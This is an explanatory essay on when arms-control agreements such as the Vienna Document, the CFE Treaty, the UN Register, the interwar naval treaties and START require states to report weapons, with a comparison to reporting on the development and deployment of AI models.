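# When States Must Report a Weapon: Development, Entry into Service, and the Case of AI Models

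## At what points in a weapon's life can a duty to report begin?

Military transparency agreements oblige states to tell one another about the weapons they hold, build or move. Governments accept the intrusion because a state that knows little about a rival's arsenal tends to prepare for the worst. The rival responds with preparations of its own, and both end up poorer and no safer. Daase and Kuhn describe this spiral as the security dilemma in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, an online course from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. They say agreements can ease it by capping weapons or by reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's forces and intentions.

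An agreement on reporting has to specify when the duty starts. Years can pass between the first study of a weapon and its delivery to soldiers, and negotiators could start the duty at almost any point in between. They have mostly chosen a late point, either the weapon's entry into service (when armed forces receive it for operational use) or its export. The Vienna Document, a package of transparency measures among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), is the typical example. Governments that want reports on artificial intelligence now face the same choice, since developers can spend a long time building and testing an AI model before anyone outside relies on it.

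### The stages of a weapon's life

Officials and scholars divide a weapon's life in different ways. A glossary entry from DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages American arms sales, starts with the first consideration of the need for a weapon and ends with its disposal. Serge Sur and Alan Crawford list research and development, testing, production, deployment, storage, transfers and withdrawal in *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments* (2023), a 1992 collection that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research later put online. Under either division, the state's own officials can usually date each step, but outsiders can see some steps well and others hardly at all.

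Research produces knowledge more than objects. Scientists study whether an effect is usable, mostly in laboratories and on computers, and their work often has civilian uses too. An outsider can read their papers, study public budgets, notice when a group of specialists stops publishing, and photograph the buildings from orbit, but none of this establishes what the work is for. This problem is extreme in biology. Daase and Kuhn explain that states went without any verification of biological weapons because nobody could control every public and private facility capable of making them.

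Development is the work between research and production: design, prototypes and testing. A state can divide it into many phases, as the United States does for nuclear weapons. A video from the trade publisher Tech Briefs lists research and concept as the first phase, then a study of feasibility and resources, then warhead design and prototype testing, then production engineering. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle Fact Sheet* describes some of the documents produced in sustaining the stockpile. One design phase ends when officials release a joint project plan and a report on the weapon's design and cost. Engineers then run experiments and tests to validate the selected option. The release of such documents would give a duty to report a precise starting point, but satellites could not detect it, so other states would have to trust the reported date or send someone to read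 the files.

A prototype is at least a physical object, but it may spend most of its life in a hangar, and outsiders can observe it only when engineers take it outdoors. Even then, it can mislead them, because a prototype may differ a good deal from the weapon that follows it, and some prototypes never lead to a weapon.

Testing is often the part of development that other states can detect most easily. During a flight test, a missile transmits telemetry, automatic measurements that engineers use to judge its performance, and another state can try to intercept the signal. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon of arms control terms, explain that seismic stations can usually tell such an explosion from an earthquake, while underwater microphones and low-frequency sound detectors monitor the sea and the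 air. Many other tests, such as a bench trial of guidance software, produce no such signals and are as hard to detect as research.

Testing also involves several events. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) describes an American process in which engineers carry out production verification tests, and the phase then ends with operational testing to support the decision to begin full-rate production. If an agreement requires a state to report at "the test" without specifying which one, the state could choose between dates that are far apart.

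Once production starts, satellite images can show factory halls, storage yards and rail sidings, but not the assembly floor. To count a plant's output, an outsider needs the owner's cooperation, for instance through portal monitoring, in which sensors or resident inspectors record all traffic through the gates. This method suits large objects such as long-range missiles, which are hard to sneak past a gate, but not guidance chips, which are easy to hide.

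When a weapon enters service, it moves from a closed test range to a base, along with crews, shelters and spare parts. In the American process that the National Research Council describes, a system that passes its operational test generally enters full-rate production and fielding at the same time. Foreign satellites can then photograph ships, aircraft and missile silos repeatedly, and foreign officers may encounter the weapon on exercises. Export improves the evidence further, because the importing government has its own record of the transfer and anyone with both governments' reports can compare them.

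Weapons in storage are again hidden from other states. Retirement can be made visible: a state that wants to show it has retired its aircraft can break them up in the open and leave the pieces where satellites will pass over them. A state can also retire weapons secretly, but it seldom has much reason to.

### The kinds of report

A few terms recur in all these agreements, and some of them sound more alike than they are.

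- A reporting trigger is the event that starts a duty to report. Tulliu and Schmalberger give the introduction of a new weapon system as one typical example.
- A declaration is a statement by a state about what it holds or does, usually on a fixed date. Under the Vienna Document 1999, whose text CVCE (2005) reproduces, states exchange information every year on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces.
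- A notification is a message about a single event, which the state sends before the event or within a set time after it. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1989 to give each other 14 days' notice of major strategic exercises involving heavy bombers.
- A demonstration is a showing of a new weapon to other states; the START nuclear treaties use the word exhibition. An OSCE decision of 2010 obliges the first state that deploys a new type of major weapon in the agreed zone to arrange one.
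- An inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials who check the facts on the spot. In a baseline inspection they compare the missiles at a base with the number that the owner declared.

States also monitor each other without asking permission, using their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. These sensors can observe from far away, but Tulliu and Schmalberger point out that distance limits what a state can learn from them. Declarations supply some of the missing information and give inspectors something to check.

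An annual reporting schedule can delay disclosure after the trigger has occurred. If a state declares its holdings once a year and a weapon enters service the day after the cut-off date, the weapon stays out of the record until the following year's declaration. A notification avoids this delay, but it covers only the event that the agreement names. The duty to report can also depend on what counts as a new type, meaning a model that the agreement treats as distinct from those already declared. A state that can present a new missile as a modest upgrade of an old one may not have to report it as new.

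### What the information is for

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Arms Control?*, arms control agreements can limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons, and can also create transparency. How early a state has to report depends a good deal on which of these purposes the agreement serves.

Some agreements, known as confidence- and security-building measures, serve only to build trust between states. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe them as working on perceptions instead of capabilities. Preparations for attack and for defence look much alike, so a nervous government may misread an exercise as the start of a war and strike first. Its best protection against this mistake is regular information about the other side's forces and habits, which makes anything unusual easier to notice. According to an OSCE account of the Vienna Document, notice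 of exercises exposes short-term build-ups, while information on new equipment and defence planning helps states predict how each other's capabilities will develop over the long run. Neither use requires exact numbers, because an error of a few tanks in a declaration makes nobody much less safe.

An agreement that limits numbers requires stricter reporting. If each side may keep 500 launchers, the parties need a definition of a launcher, an opening inventory, and an update whenever a launcher changes hands, place or condition, because the 501st is a violation. The duty to report therefore tends to begin when a weapon becomes a countable object, such as when it leaves the factory, and doesn't cover unfinished designs. It tends to begin earlier when an agreement limits a property of the weapon. If the parties cap a missile's range, they will want data from its flight tests, since a missile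 in its canister reveals little about how far it can fly.

Complete elimination is arithmetically a numerical limit set at zero, as Daase and Kuhn treat it, but inspectors need different information to check a ban than to check a ceiling. Under a ceiling, they can start from the declared weapons. Under a ban, an honest state has no weapons to declare and a cheating state will declare none, so their declarations look the same. Inspectors therefore have to look for unlisted plants, materials and equipment that someone could use to make the weapon. This is why a ban that is meant to be checked tends to cover production and sometimes development, and why it so often affects civilian industry.

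The categories overlap in practice. Tulliu and Schmalberger class confidence-building measures as a form of arms control. They also report a common argument that hostile states can accept such measures more easily than limits because the measures leave sensitive military interests alone, but they add that nobody can establish this in advance for every case. Their caution seems justified. Yearly lists of tanks in service and of prototypes would both be called confidence-building measures, but the list of prototypes could reveal a great deal, while the list of tanks would reveal little that satellites have not already shown.

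### AI models, training and deployment

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. The numbers determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Computers set them in a training run by passing many examples through the model, measuring the error in its outputs, and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The run produces a new set of weights, which staff can copy like any other file. Developers measure the amount of computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. For the most common design of language model, a rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion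 fragments would therefore need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before the run begins, but two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

Deployment means putting a model to operational use, whether the users are customers, soldiers or the developer's own staff. Use by the developer's staff is called internal deployment, and it has no close parallel in weapons. A model can help write the code for its successor before any outsider has used it, whereas a prototype tank does not help its engineers design the next tank. Daase and Kuhn warn that emerging technologies such as AI are often intangible, and that nobody can count autonomous functions the way they count launchers. Miotto still sees a use for older tools, and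 argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states should draw on that document when they design confidence-building measures for military AI. This leaves open whether those measures should also adopt the document's late trigger for reporting.

### Moving the trigger earlier

Daase and Kuhn observe that governments have negotiated most arms control agreements only after the weapons were already in the field. They attribute the rarity of earlier action to states' reluctance to limit a technology that may give them an advantage. A duty to report restricts a state less than a limit does, because the state can report a prototype and keep building it. But a duty that begins during development depends heavily on intrusive checks, because satellites can photograph so little at that stage. Daase and Kuhn call it paradoxical that states accept such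 checks mainly where some trust already exists, since the checks are then hardest to get where suspicion makes them most necessary.

A report during development would give other states time to object, prepare or open talks while engineers can still change the design and before the government has paid for a fleet. But it might also give rivals a useful idea, or cause alarm over a project that its sponsors drop a year later. Officials would also have a motive to label development work as "research" for as long as they could. For both missiles and AI models, the choice of when reporting should begin therefore depends on how much useful warning an earlier report would provide, and how much secrecy, accuracy and willingness to take part would be lost in exchange.

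## Which rules make states report a weapon only once it is fielded or exported?

Two European agreements, the Vienna Document and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), require states to report a weapon at or close to its entry into service. The United Nations also keeps a worldwide register to which governments report weapons that cross a border. Reports under the European agreements reveal little about earlier development work. It may appear only as, for example, a budget heading, a general sentence about procurement or one number in a yearly table, so neighbouring states have to guess the details.

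### New weapons under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a political commitment, so a government that ignores it does not break the law. The participating states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the OSCE, adopted it in 1990 and have updated it four times. The edition now in use is the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011).

The Vienna Document's rules on new weapons grew in stages. The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) already required states to tell each other by 15 December which major weapons they planned to deploy in the following calendar year. They had to give the type and name of each weapon, the total number and, where possible, the number going to each unit. They also had to state how far the new weapons would add to old ones or replace them. This may be the most useful item, since fifty new tanks that replace old ones are less worrying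 than fifty extra. But the 1990 text had no rule on technical data for new types, and its chapter on contacts covered visits to air bases and exchanges between officers but no demonstrations of new weapons. Neighbouring states would therefore have learned little about a new weapon beyond its name and numbers.

The CSCE's *Vienna Document 1992* (1992) required some of the missing details. For a battle tank, each state now had to give the type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight. For a new type or version, it also had to state the track width, whether the tank had night vision, additional armour and snorkelling equipment, and whether it could float. Photographs from the side, front and above came with the data.

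Most of these answers are a number or a yes or no. They would help an inspector recognise the vehicle among parked tanks and count it correctly, but they reveal little about how well it fights. The list has no entry for armour thickness or for the software that aims the gun. Anyone adapting the document to AI would have to fill that gap.

Under paragraph 11.2 of the 2011 edition, a state must provide these data when it first reports plans to deploy the new type or, at the latest, when it first deploys it. Paragraphs 13 and 14 cover the plans themselves and keep the 15 December date and one-year horizon from 1990. Strictly speaking, then, a plan to deploy triggers the reporting, and this comes a little before entry into service.

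The length of notice depends on the deployment date. Other states get 17 days' notice if the first tanks reach their unit on 1 January, and more than a year's if they arrive on 31 December. A government that wanted to give as little warning as possible could schedule its deployments for January. A late change of plan can remove the warning altogether. If a government decides in March to field a weapon in June, the plans it filed the previous December won't mention the weapon, and it need not supply the technical data until the weapon is deployed.

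Paragraph 11.2 covers new "types or versions", so a state can't avoid sending data by calling its new tank an upgrade of the old one. The rule on demonstrations applies only to new types. A state that upgrades a tank would therefore probably have to send data but not hold a demonstration, although states could argue at length about whether the tank is a new type or only a new version.

States also exchange information on defence planning, which extends further into the future. Under paragraph 15.2.5, they make a general statement on the procurement of major equipment. A forthcoming government can reveal a purchase here years before it appears in any deployment plan. But a government could also truthfully state only that its army intends to modernise its armoured forces, without saying which tank it will buy or how many.

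### Demonstrations and the decision of 2010

Under paragraph 31, the first state to deploy a new type in the zone (broadly, Europe) must demonstrate it at the earliest opportunity, and within a year of the start of deployment. States that adopt the same type later do not have to demonstrate it.

In November 2010 the participating states amended this paragraph so that a demonstration could take place before formal deployment. The reason given in the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010) is to make it easier to combine demonstrations with other events, not to make states report earlier. The OSCE's article on the update, *Vienna Document 2011*, adds that combining them saves money. This is plausible because, under the 1990 rules for visits to air bases, each invited government paid for its own delegates' travel to the meeting point, so combining two events would spare dozens of governments the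 cost of a second trip.

The exception is also narrow. States may use it only in exceptional cases, during some phase of the deployment process, and only if the weapon is physically available. A prototype five years away from its first regiment would be unlikely to qualify. The amendment allows a state to show its weapon early but doesn't require it to, so a government can still wait the full year.

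Governments did not seem to be pressing for earlier reporting either. The OSCE article reports that about eighteen further proposals were under discussion at the time, and those it describes concerned larger inspection quotas, lower thresholds for announcing exercises, notice of large military transits and information on naval forces. None of these would have made states report a weapon during development.

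### What counted under the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed on 19 November 1990, was legally binding and limited the number of weapons they could hold. Each bloc could keep up to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The treaty set similar ceilings for armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

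Under Article III, a weapon in one of the five categories counted towards the ceilings unless it met one of seven exceptions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the treaty, *Article III*. The state claiming an exception had to prove that it applied. Two exceptions covered the early part of a weapon's life. A weapon did not count while it was being manufactured, including during manufacturing-related testing, or while the state used it exclusively for research and development. The other exceptions covered museum pieces, weapons awaiting disposal, weapons awaiting export, some vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces, and weapons crossing the area within seven days.

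A state could abuse an exception for research by keeping a few hundred extra tanks and calling them research vehicles. To prevent this, the treaty required each state to apply every exception in line with its "normal practices". The commentary gives the example of a state that held about 50 tanks for research for years before the treaty and then declares 500. The other parties could treat the 500 as inconsistent with its normal practices, and the exception would not apply.

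This test works well at the extremes. It helps much less when a state goes from 50 research tanks to 70, because the extra 20 could be for a new project or could be tanks the government wants to leave out of its count. A party had to explain an unusually high number only if it reported one in more than two successive yearly exchanges and another party asked for reasons in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee. A state that first reported an inflated figure in December 2031 would therefore owe no explanation until its third declaration, in December 2033.

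The commentary records a dispute over which organisations' weapons counted, but not one over research weapons. The Soviet Union maintained that tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery held by its naval infantry, coastal defence forces, Strategic Rocket Forces and civil defence units fell outside the limits. The other 21 signatories disagreed. The dispute delayed ratification for several months, until the Soviet Union accepted binding statements that kept its total holdings within the ceilings and set separate limits for the Strategic Rocket Forces. The example of the 500 research tanks is hypothetical, so it shows what the drafters feared but isn't evidence that any state tried it. The Soviet case does suggest that a government under a ceiling will try hard to classify weapons in ways that exempt them.

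### What CFE parties reported, and when

A weapon could be exempt from the ceilings and still appear in the yearly reports. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (Federation of American Scientists copy) lists what each party had to send by 15 December, and the level of detail required varied greatly with the weapon's status.

For tanks in service, a party reported the unit that held them, the unit's peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of tanks of each type. For tanks used exclusively in research, it reported one national total. Other states might learn that a country had sixteen battle tanks in research, but not which tanks they were or what the engineers were doing with them. If some of these tanks stood at a site the party had declared for inspection, it also had to identify the site and give the site's total. Prototypes at a company's undeclared test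 range would have appeared only in the national total.

States did not have to report tanks in manufacture at all. The protocol's section on weapons outside the armed forces but still of possible military importance lists research vehicles, vehicles awaiting disposal, vehicles awaiting export and several other groups, but not vehicles on the production line. A party that wanted to hide a late prototype therefore had a reason to call it a new product undergoing manufacturing tests, because that label removed it even from the total. The normal-practices test applied here too, but other states would have had trouble using it because they had no declared figure to compare with earlier years.

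The reporting rules for tanks awaiting export fell between the two. A state reported how many it had and identified any site that normally held more than 15 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns awaiting export. It could therefore have to disclose more about 16 tanks awaiting export than about 16 prototypes of a tank never seen abroad.

Each December, parties separately reported the numbers and types of treaty-limited weapons that had entered service with their armed forces during the previous 12 months. A new tank could therefore be in service for almost a year before it was reported, whereas under the Vienna Document states report the deployments they are planning.

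Two quicker notifications might incidentally have revealed a new tank. A party had to announce permanent changes in the organisation of its forces 42 days in advance, so other parties would have learned of a new tank regiment before it was formed, although the notice did not have to mention its equipment. A party also had to report within five days if a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more. Adding four tanks to a battalion of 40 would have required a report, but replacing all 40 with new ones would not, because the total stayed the same.

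### Research as a line in the budget

Reports of military spending are the only measure that covers a weapon from the start of its development. In December 1980 the United Nations adopted a standard form for these reports, which states file voluntarily and which includes research and development as a heading.

The Vienna Document uses the same categories. In 1990 the participating states promised to exchange their budgets for the coming fiscal year within two months of approval. Any state then had two more months to ask another for clarification, and the state asked was to make every effort to answer promptly. In the 2011 edition, paragraph 15.3 covers past spending and paragraph 15.4 covers future budgets.

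A single figure for military research spending can hide a new weapon project. If a country that spends 2 billion euros a year on military research starts a tank project costing 100 million a year, the total rises by 5 per cent. A new aircraft engine, a delay on a submarine or a few years of inflation might raise it by about as much. If a company pays for the early design work itself in the hope of a later contract, the total may not change at all. The right to ask questions is therefore probably more useful than the figure itself. A neighbour would learn something from an evasive answer about a sudden rise, though not that the project was a tank.

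### One tank, 2027 to 2037

To see how these rules fit together, suppose that a European state begins developing a tank in 2027, has its first prototypes in 2031, signs a production contract in 2033 and deploys the first tanks in June 2036. Suppose also that the state takes part fully in both the Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty. This is now unrealistic, but it shows what states would report if they followed the rules.

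For the first four years, the only sign of the new tank is the budget. In 2031, the engineers finish four prototypes. If the state already had 12 tanks in research, its CFE declaration on 15 December 2031 gives a total of 16. This assumes that the prototypes carry their guns, because the treaty defines a battle tank partly by its gun. Other parties see the figure rise by four, but they can't tell whether the state has designed its first new tank in a generation or borrowed four old ones to test a different kind of track.

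The 2033 contract may appear in the general statement on procurement, and procurement spending should also start to rise. The factory builds the tanks during 2034 and 2035, and the CFE tables omit them because they are still in manufacture.

On 15 December 2035 the state files its deployment plans for 2036. This is the first time any of the rules requires it to name the tank, state how many it will deploy, and provide the technical data and photographs. Development began eight or nine years earlier, the contract is at least two years old, and deployment is about six months away.

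| Date | What happens | What other states receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Development begins | A research heading in the budget |
| 15 December 2031 | Prototypes exist | A higher CFE total of research tanks, with no type |
| 2033 | The state signs a production contract | Possibly a mention in the general statement on procurement |
| 2034–2035 | The factory builds the first tanks | Nothing under the CFE Treaty |
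| 15 December 2035 | The state files its plans for 2036 | Name, numbers, technical data and photographs |
| June 2036 | The first tanks enter service | A CFE notification within five days, if a unit's total changes by 10 per cent or more |
| 15 December 2036 | Yearly CFE exchange | Numbers and types that entered service in the past 12 months |
| By June 2037 | Deadline for the demonstration | A look at the tank, if this state was the first to deploy it |

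A neighbour could learn more than the table suggests by reading the entries together. The budget shows that research spending has been rising since 2027, the CFE total shows that some of the activity concerns tanks, and the statement on procurement shows that the army plans to buy something. By the end of 2033, the neighbour could reasonably guess that a new tank was coming, but would not know its name, quantity or date. In a country with a free press and a parliament that discusses defence openly, newspapers would probably have published those details years earlier. The declarations add most in countries where the press doesn't report such details, but governments there are also likely to keep their statements as general as they can.

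If an allied country in the zone buys the tank and fields it in 2035, the buyer becomes the first state to deploy the type and must hold a demonstration. The developer must still report its own plans and data, although it can certify that the data the buyer has already sent are valid for its own tanks. Suppose instead that in December 2035 the government expects to deploy the tank in January 2037, so its plans for 2036 omit the tank. If the factory runs ahead of schedule and the first tanks arrive in November 2036, other states lose the six months' notice even though the government has broken no rule.

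### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

If the state later sells its tank abroad, it should also report the sale to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991. The Assembly asks governments to report by 31 May each year their exports and imports of major weapons during the previous calendar year, in seven categories that run from battle tanks to warships and missiles. If the first tanks go to a foreign buyer in 2038, the seller and the buyer should both report them by the end of May 2039, so that each report can be checked against the other.

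Governments may also report their total holdings and what they bought from their own factories, but neither is required. In the example, the tanks delivered to the home army in 2036 would appear in the Register in 2037 only if the government chose to include them.

A country without an arms industry that imports 100 tanks can expect the purchase to appear in the Register, through either its own report or the seller's, but a country that builds 100 tanks for itself does not have to report them. The Register can therefore show that a government is buying unusually large numbers of weapons abroad, but it was never likely to show what an industrial power was preparing at home, and it does not cover research.

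Government experts review the Register every few years, and the General Assembly usually follows with a resolution. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists resolutions from 2016, 2019 and 2022. The 2022 review kept the basic design, with transfers in the main part and domestic production among the voluntary additions. Reporting starts just as late under other agreements, including the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members report their exports and imports every year, and the Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, under which the reporting period begins when a weapon enters a state's inventory.

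### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Register is in the best condition. The Secretary-General's 2025 report, dated 22 July, contains 157 pages of government returns and is still based on the 2022 resolution (United Nations, 2025). The Register also receives reports made under the Arms Trade Treaty. According to slides on the ATT annual reports, states also sent 41 of their 70 reports on 2025 to UNODA, compared with 31 of 80 for 2021.

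The Vienna Document still exists, at least formally. States are supposed to reissue it every five years or sooner, but the German Federal Foreign Office writes that this has been impossible since 2016 and blames Russia. Germany and other states submitted the last package of proposed updates in 2019.

Russia has reduced its participation in stages. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reports that in early January 2022, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the visits that let other states verify the yearly data. A year later it stopped sending the data. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) dates the letter announcing this to 16 January. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) puts the letter in 2022, apparently by mistake, since it concerned the data for 2023.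 In the letter, Russia cited Ukraine's decision not to take part in the 2023 exchange and the Czech Republic's suspension of its own commitments towards Russia. In March 2023 Russia confirmed the decision but reportedly added that it was not renouncing the Vienna Document.

Russia later extended its refusal to the defence-planning chapter, which includes the statement on procurement and the budgets. In June 2025, Kravchenko (2025), a Russian delegate to the OSCE's security forum, confirmed in *О выполнении военно-политических обязательств, принятых в рамках ОБСЕ* that Russia had sent no defence-planning data for 2024. He argued that any information would reach states that were not meeting their own commitments, and that Russia's opponents had repeatedly passed information on Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks.

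The complaint about reciprocity has some basis. Kravchenko lists missing or late notifications to Russia from more than a dozen countries, by name and form number, and says that Ukraine has stopped sending its yearly data altogether. He offers no evidence for the claim about attacks. Even if it were true, it would apply mainly to the coordinates of bases and headquarters, since a list of the new weapons an army plans to deploy next year would be of little use for aiming a missile. But states send the coordinates and the plans in the same yearly package, so a government that objects to sending one tends to withhold both.

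Russia has not left the forum. In May 2026 the head of its delegation complained there about NATO exercises near the Russian and Belarusian borders (Zhdanova, 2026, *О провокационной военной деятельности стран Запада*). Western delegates say that information about these exercises calms the situation, but she asked how details of military preparations against Russia could reduce the danger of war. Her question was partly rhetoric, but it points to a real weakness of confidence-building measures. A notification can show that an exercise or a new weapon is what the notifying state claims, but if a neighbour believes that state is preparing for war, an accurate notification may only confirm the belief.

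Russia formally remains a participant. Antena 3's *Bazele din România n-au fost inspectate de Rusia în 2023* reports a statement in which Romania's defence ministry still counts both countries as signatories and notes that Russia last made a verification visit to Romania in 2021. If the imaginary tank were Russian, and Russia kept to its present policy, other states would receive no procurement statement or budget figures in the years before December 2035, and neither the plans nor the technical data that month.

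The CFE Treaty has fared worse. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, and in 2011 some NATO members stopped sending it data and accepting its inspections. According to the Kyiv Post, Russia announced in March 2015 that it was halting its participation completely. In June 2023 Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 7 November. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty, and Romania's obligations, for example, lapsed on 14 December 2023. The reporting of a yearly total of research tanks ended with these obligations, and no other instrument includes a figure that would rise when a prototype appears.

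According to Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*, President Zelensky also suspended a 1996 supplement to the treaty in September 2026. The supplement had limited Ukraine to 400 tanks, 400 infantry fighting vehicles and 350 artillery systems in the Odesa region.

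## Which agreements require reports while a weapon is being built or tested?

Agreements that require reports before entry into service mostly concern weapons that are large, expensive and few. Between the world wars these were warships. From 1991 they were the intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers limited by the START treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. A single battleship or missile submarine, unlike a single tank, could upset a military balance, so rivals wanted to know about it while it was still being built.

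### Warships between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the fleets of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could keep. The parties could replace old ships on a schedule, and each had to promptly tell the others the date it authorised a replacement, the ship's planned displacement and main dimensions, the date the yard laid the keel, and the final figures at completion. Authorisation, the first of these events, came before there was a hull to observe. A party that built a warship for a country outside the treaty also had to report when it signed the contract.

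The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the duty to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and required one report within a month after the keel was laid and another within a month after completion. Japan walked out of the talks for the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 and Italy declined to sign, which left Britain, the United States and France. They gave up limits on the size of whole fleets and kept limits on individual ships, so the exchange of information became a larger part of the agreement. Each party had to send its building programme in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to report the ship's displacement, dimensions, designed speed, machinery, guns, torpedo tubes and aircraft. Another navy could therefore change its own plans before work on the hull had started. The START treaties do not require as much detail this early.

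The accuracy of the figures depended on the governments that supplied them. The treaties measured ships by standard displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, stores and ammunition on board but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A naval attaché might learn that a yard had laid a keel, but he couldn't measure the ship's displacement, and no party had the right to inspect another's yards.

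Several governments took advantage of this by understating their ships' displacement. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although the design was about a thousand tons heavier and the finished ships were heavier still. A senior British ship designer, hearing how many guns they carried, reportedly concluded that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at the legal limit of 10,000 tons. In August 1936 one of them, the Gorizia, went to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion on board, and British dockyard staff found that she was well over the limit. Germany, which had made its own naval agreement with Britain in 1935, declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons. Her standard displacement was about 41,000 tons, but the Admiralty largely believed the German figure.

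In all three cases the other navies knew that the ship existed and roughly when it would be ready. They were wrong about its size, and they discovered the Italian lie only because of an accident. The Mogami case also suggests why it helps to require a long list of details. A government can easily misstate one number, but it is harder to invent a weight, a speed and an armament that a competent engineer would find plausible in combination.

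Early reporting did not work when a state refused to take part. Japan laid the keel of the battleship Yamato behind screens in November 1937, with a standard displacement of well over 60,000 tons. In February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan to confirm that it was not building ships above 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer, and in June the three powers raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. They had inferred from the refusal that Japan was building something larger, but they greatly underestimated its size.

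### When a strategic weapon begins to count

New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, entered into force in February 2011. It allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. To apply these ceilings, the parties had to agree when a new weapon came under the treaty. Article III of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* contains the rules, and the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains them for the Senate:

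- A new ICBM or SLBM becomes subject to the treaty when it first leaves its factory. The same rule applies to a mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries and fires an ICBM.
- A new silo becomes subject to it when workers first install and close the door.
- A launch tube on a submarine becomes subject to it when the submarine itself is first launched, meaning when the hull enters the water. Fitting out and sea trials still lie ahead.
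- A new nuclear-armed bomber becomes subject to it when its airframe first comes out of the building where workers assembled it.

In most cases the owner had five days after the event to report it, but it had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The notice listed the type of missile, the number leaving, the factory and its coordinates, and each missile's identification number. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the notice was meant to let the other side confirm the departure with its own satellites. A finished solid-fuelled missile can travel by road or rail in a closed canister, so without the notice a satellite might well miss the departure.

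Under START I (1991), American monitors had lived outside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk and checked what came through its gates. New START dropped this arrangement. The 48-hour notice was cheaper and less intrusive, but it worked only if the owner sent it. An undeclared missile could leave the plant unseen by satellites on a cloudy day. The owner could be caught later if inspectors found the missile at a base or storage site and saw that its identification number was missing from the database.

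The bomber rule had a different weakness, because flight-test centres were not open to inspection. A new bomber came under the treaty as soon as it left the assembly building, but its owner could then send it to one of these centres. The other side would know that the bomber existed and could photograph it on the runway, but had no right to inspect it up close during testing. The parties limited this gap by allowing each side no more than ten test bombers.

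That right came with the exhibition, at which each side had to show the other every new type, variant or version of a missile, mobile launcher or nuclear-armed bomber, so that inspectors could confirm its dimensions and learn to tell it from similar models. The owner chose the time and place. Exhibitions could come very late. START I had exempted the American B-2A bomber from inspection and exhibition, so Russia gained the right to an exhibition only under New START, more than two decades after the aircraft first flew in 1989.

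### Prototypes and new types

START I required closer reporting on a missile's development than its successor did. Under its *Protocol on Notifications*, a state that planned to make missiles at a new factory had to give the factory's location at least 90 days before the first missile left it. The state also had to report a new missile's length, diameter, launch weight and the greatest load it could carry to a set distance (11,000 kilometres for an ICBM) at least 48 hours before the first prototype left its factory.

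Flight tests then required further reports. The state had to announce every test. Within five days of the first test from a mobile launcher, the eighth test from a fixed one, or the departure of the twentieth prototype from the factory, whichever came first, it had to declare whether the missile would be mobile. At least a week before the eighth test, it had to report the greatest throw-weight (roughly, the load a missile can deliver) demonstrated in the first seven. It had to declare the missile a new type no later than five days after the twentieth test, and exhibit it 15 to 30 days after that declaration. If the state abandoned the missile instead, it had to report that and the number of prototypes left.

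The parties needed these data because START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) limited throw-weight and warheads as well as the number of missiles. It capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 metric tons. It also counted a new missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with, so a missile tested with ten warheads but deployed with three still counted as ten. Flight tests therefore determined how much of its allowance a state used up.

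New START had no cap on throw-weight and counted only the warheads actually on each missile, so its rules on development were lighter. The owner reported the first prototype when it arrived at a declared facility, although the 48-hour notice still applied if the missile used solid fuel. A type of missile remained a prototype until its owner had launched more than 20 of that type or deployed a launcher for it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the parties wanted to be free to change or cancel a programme before the missile counted towards the main limits.

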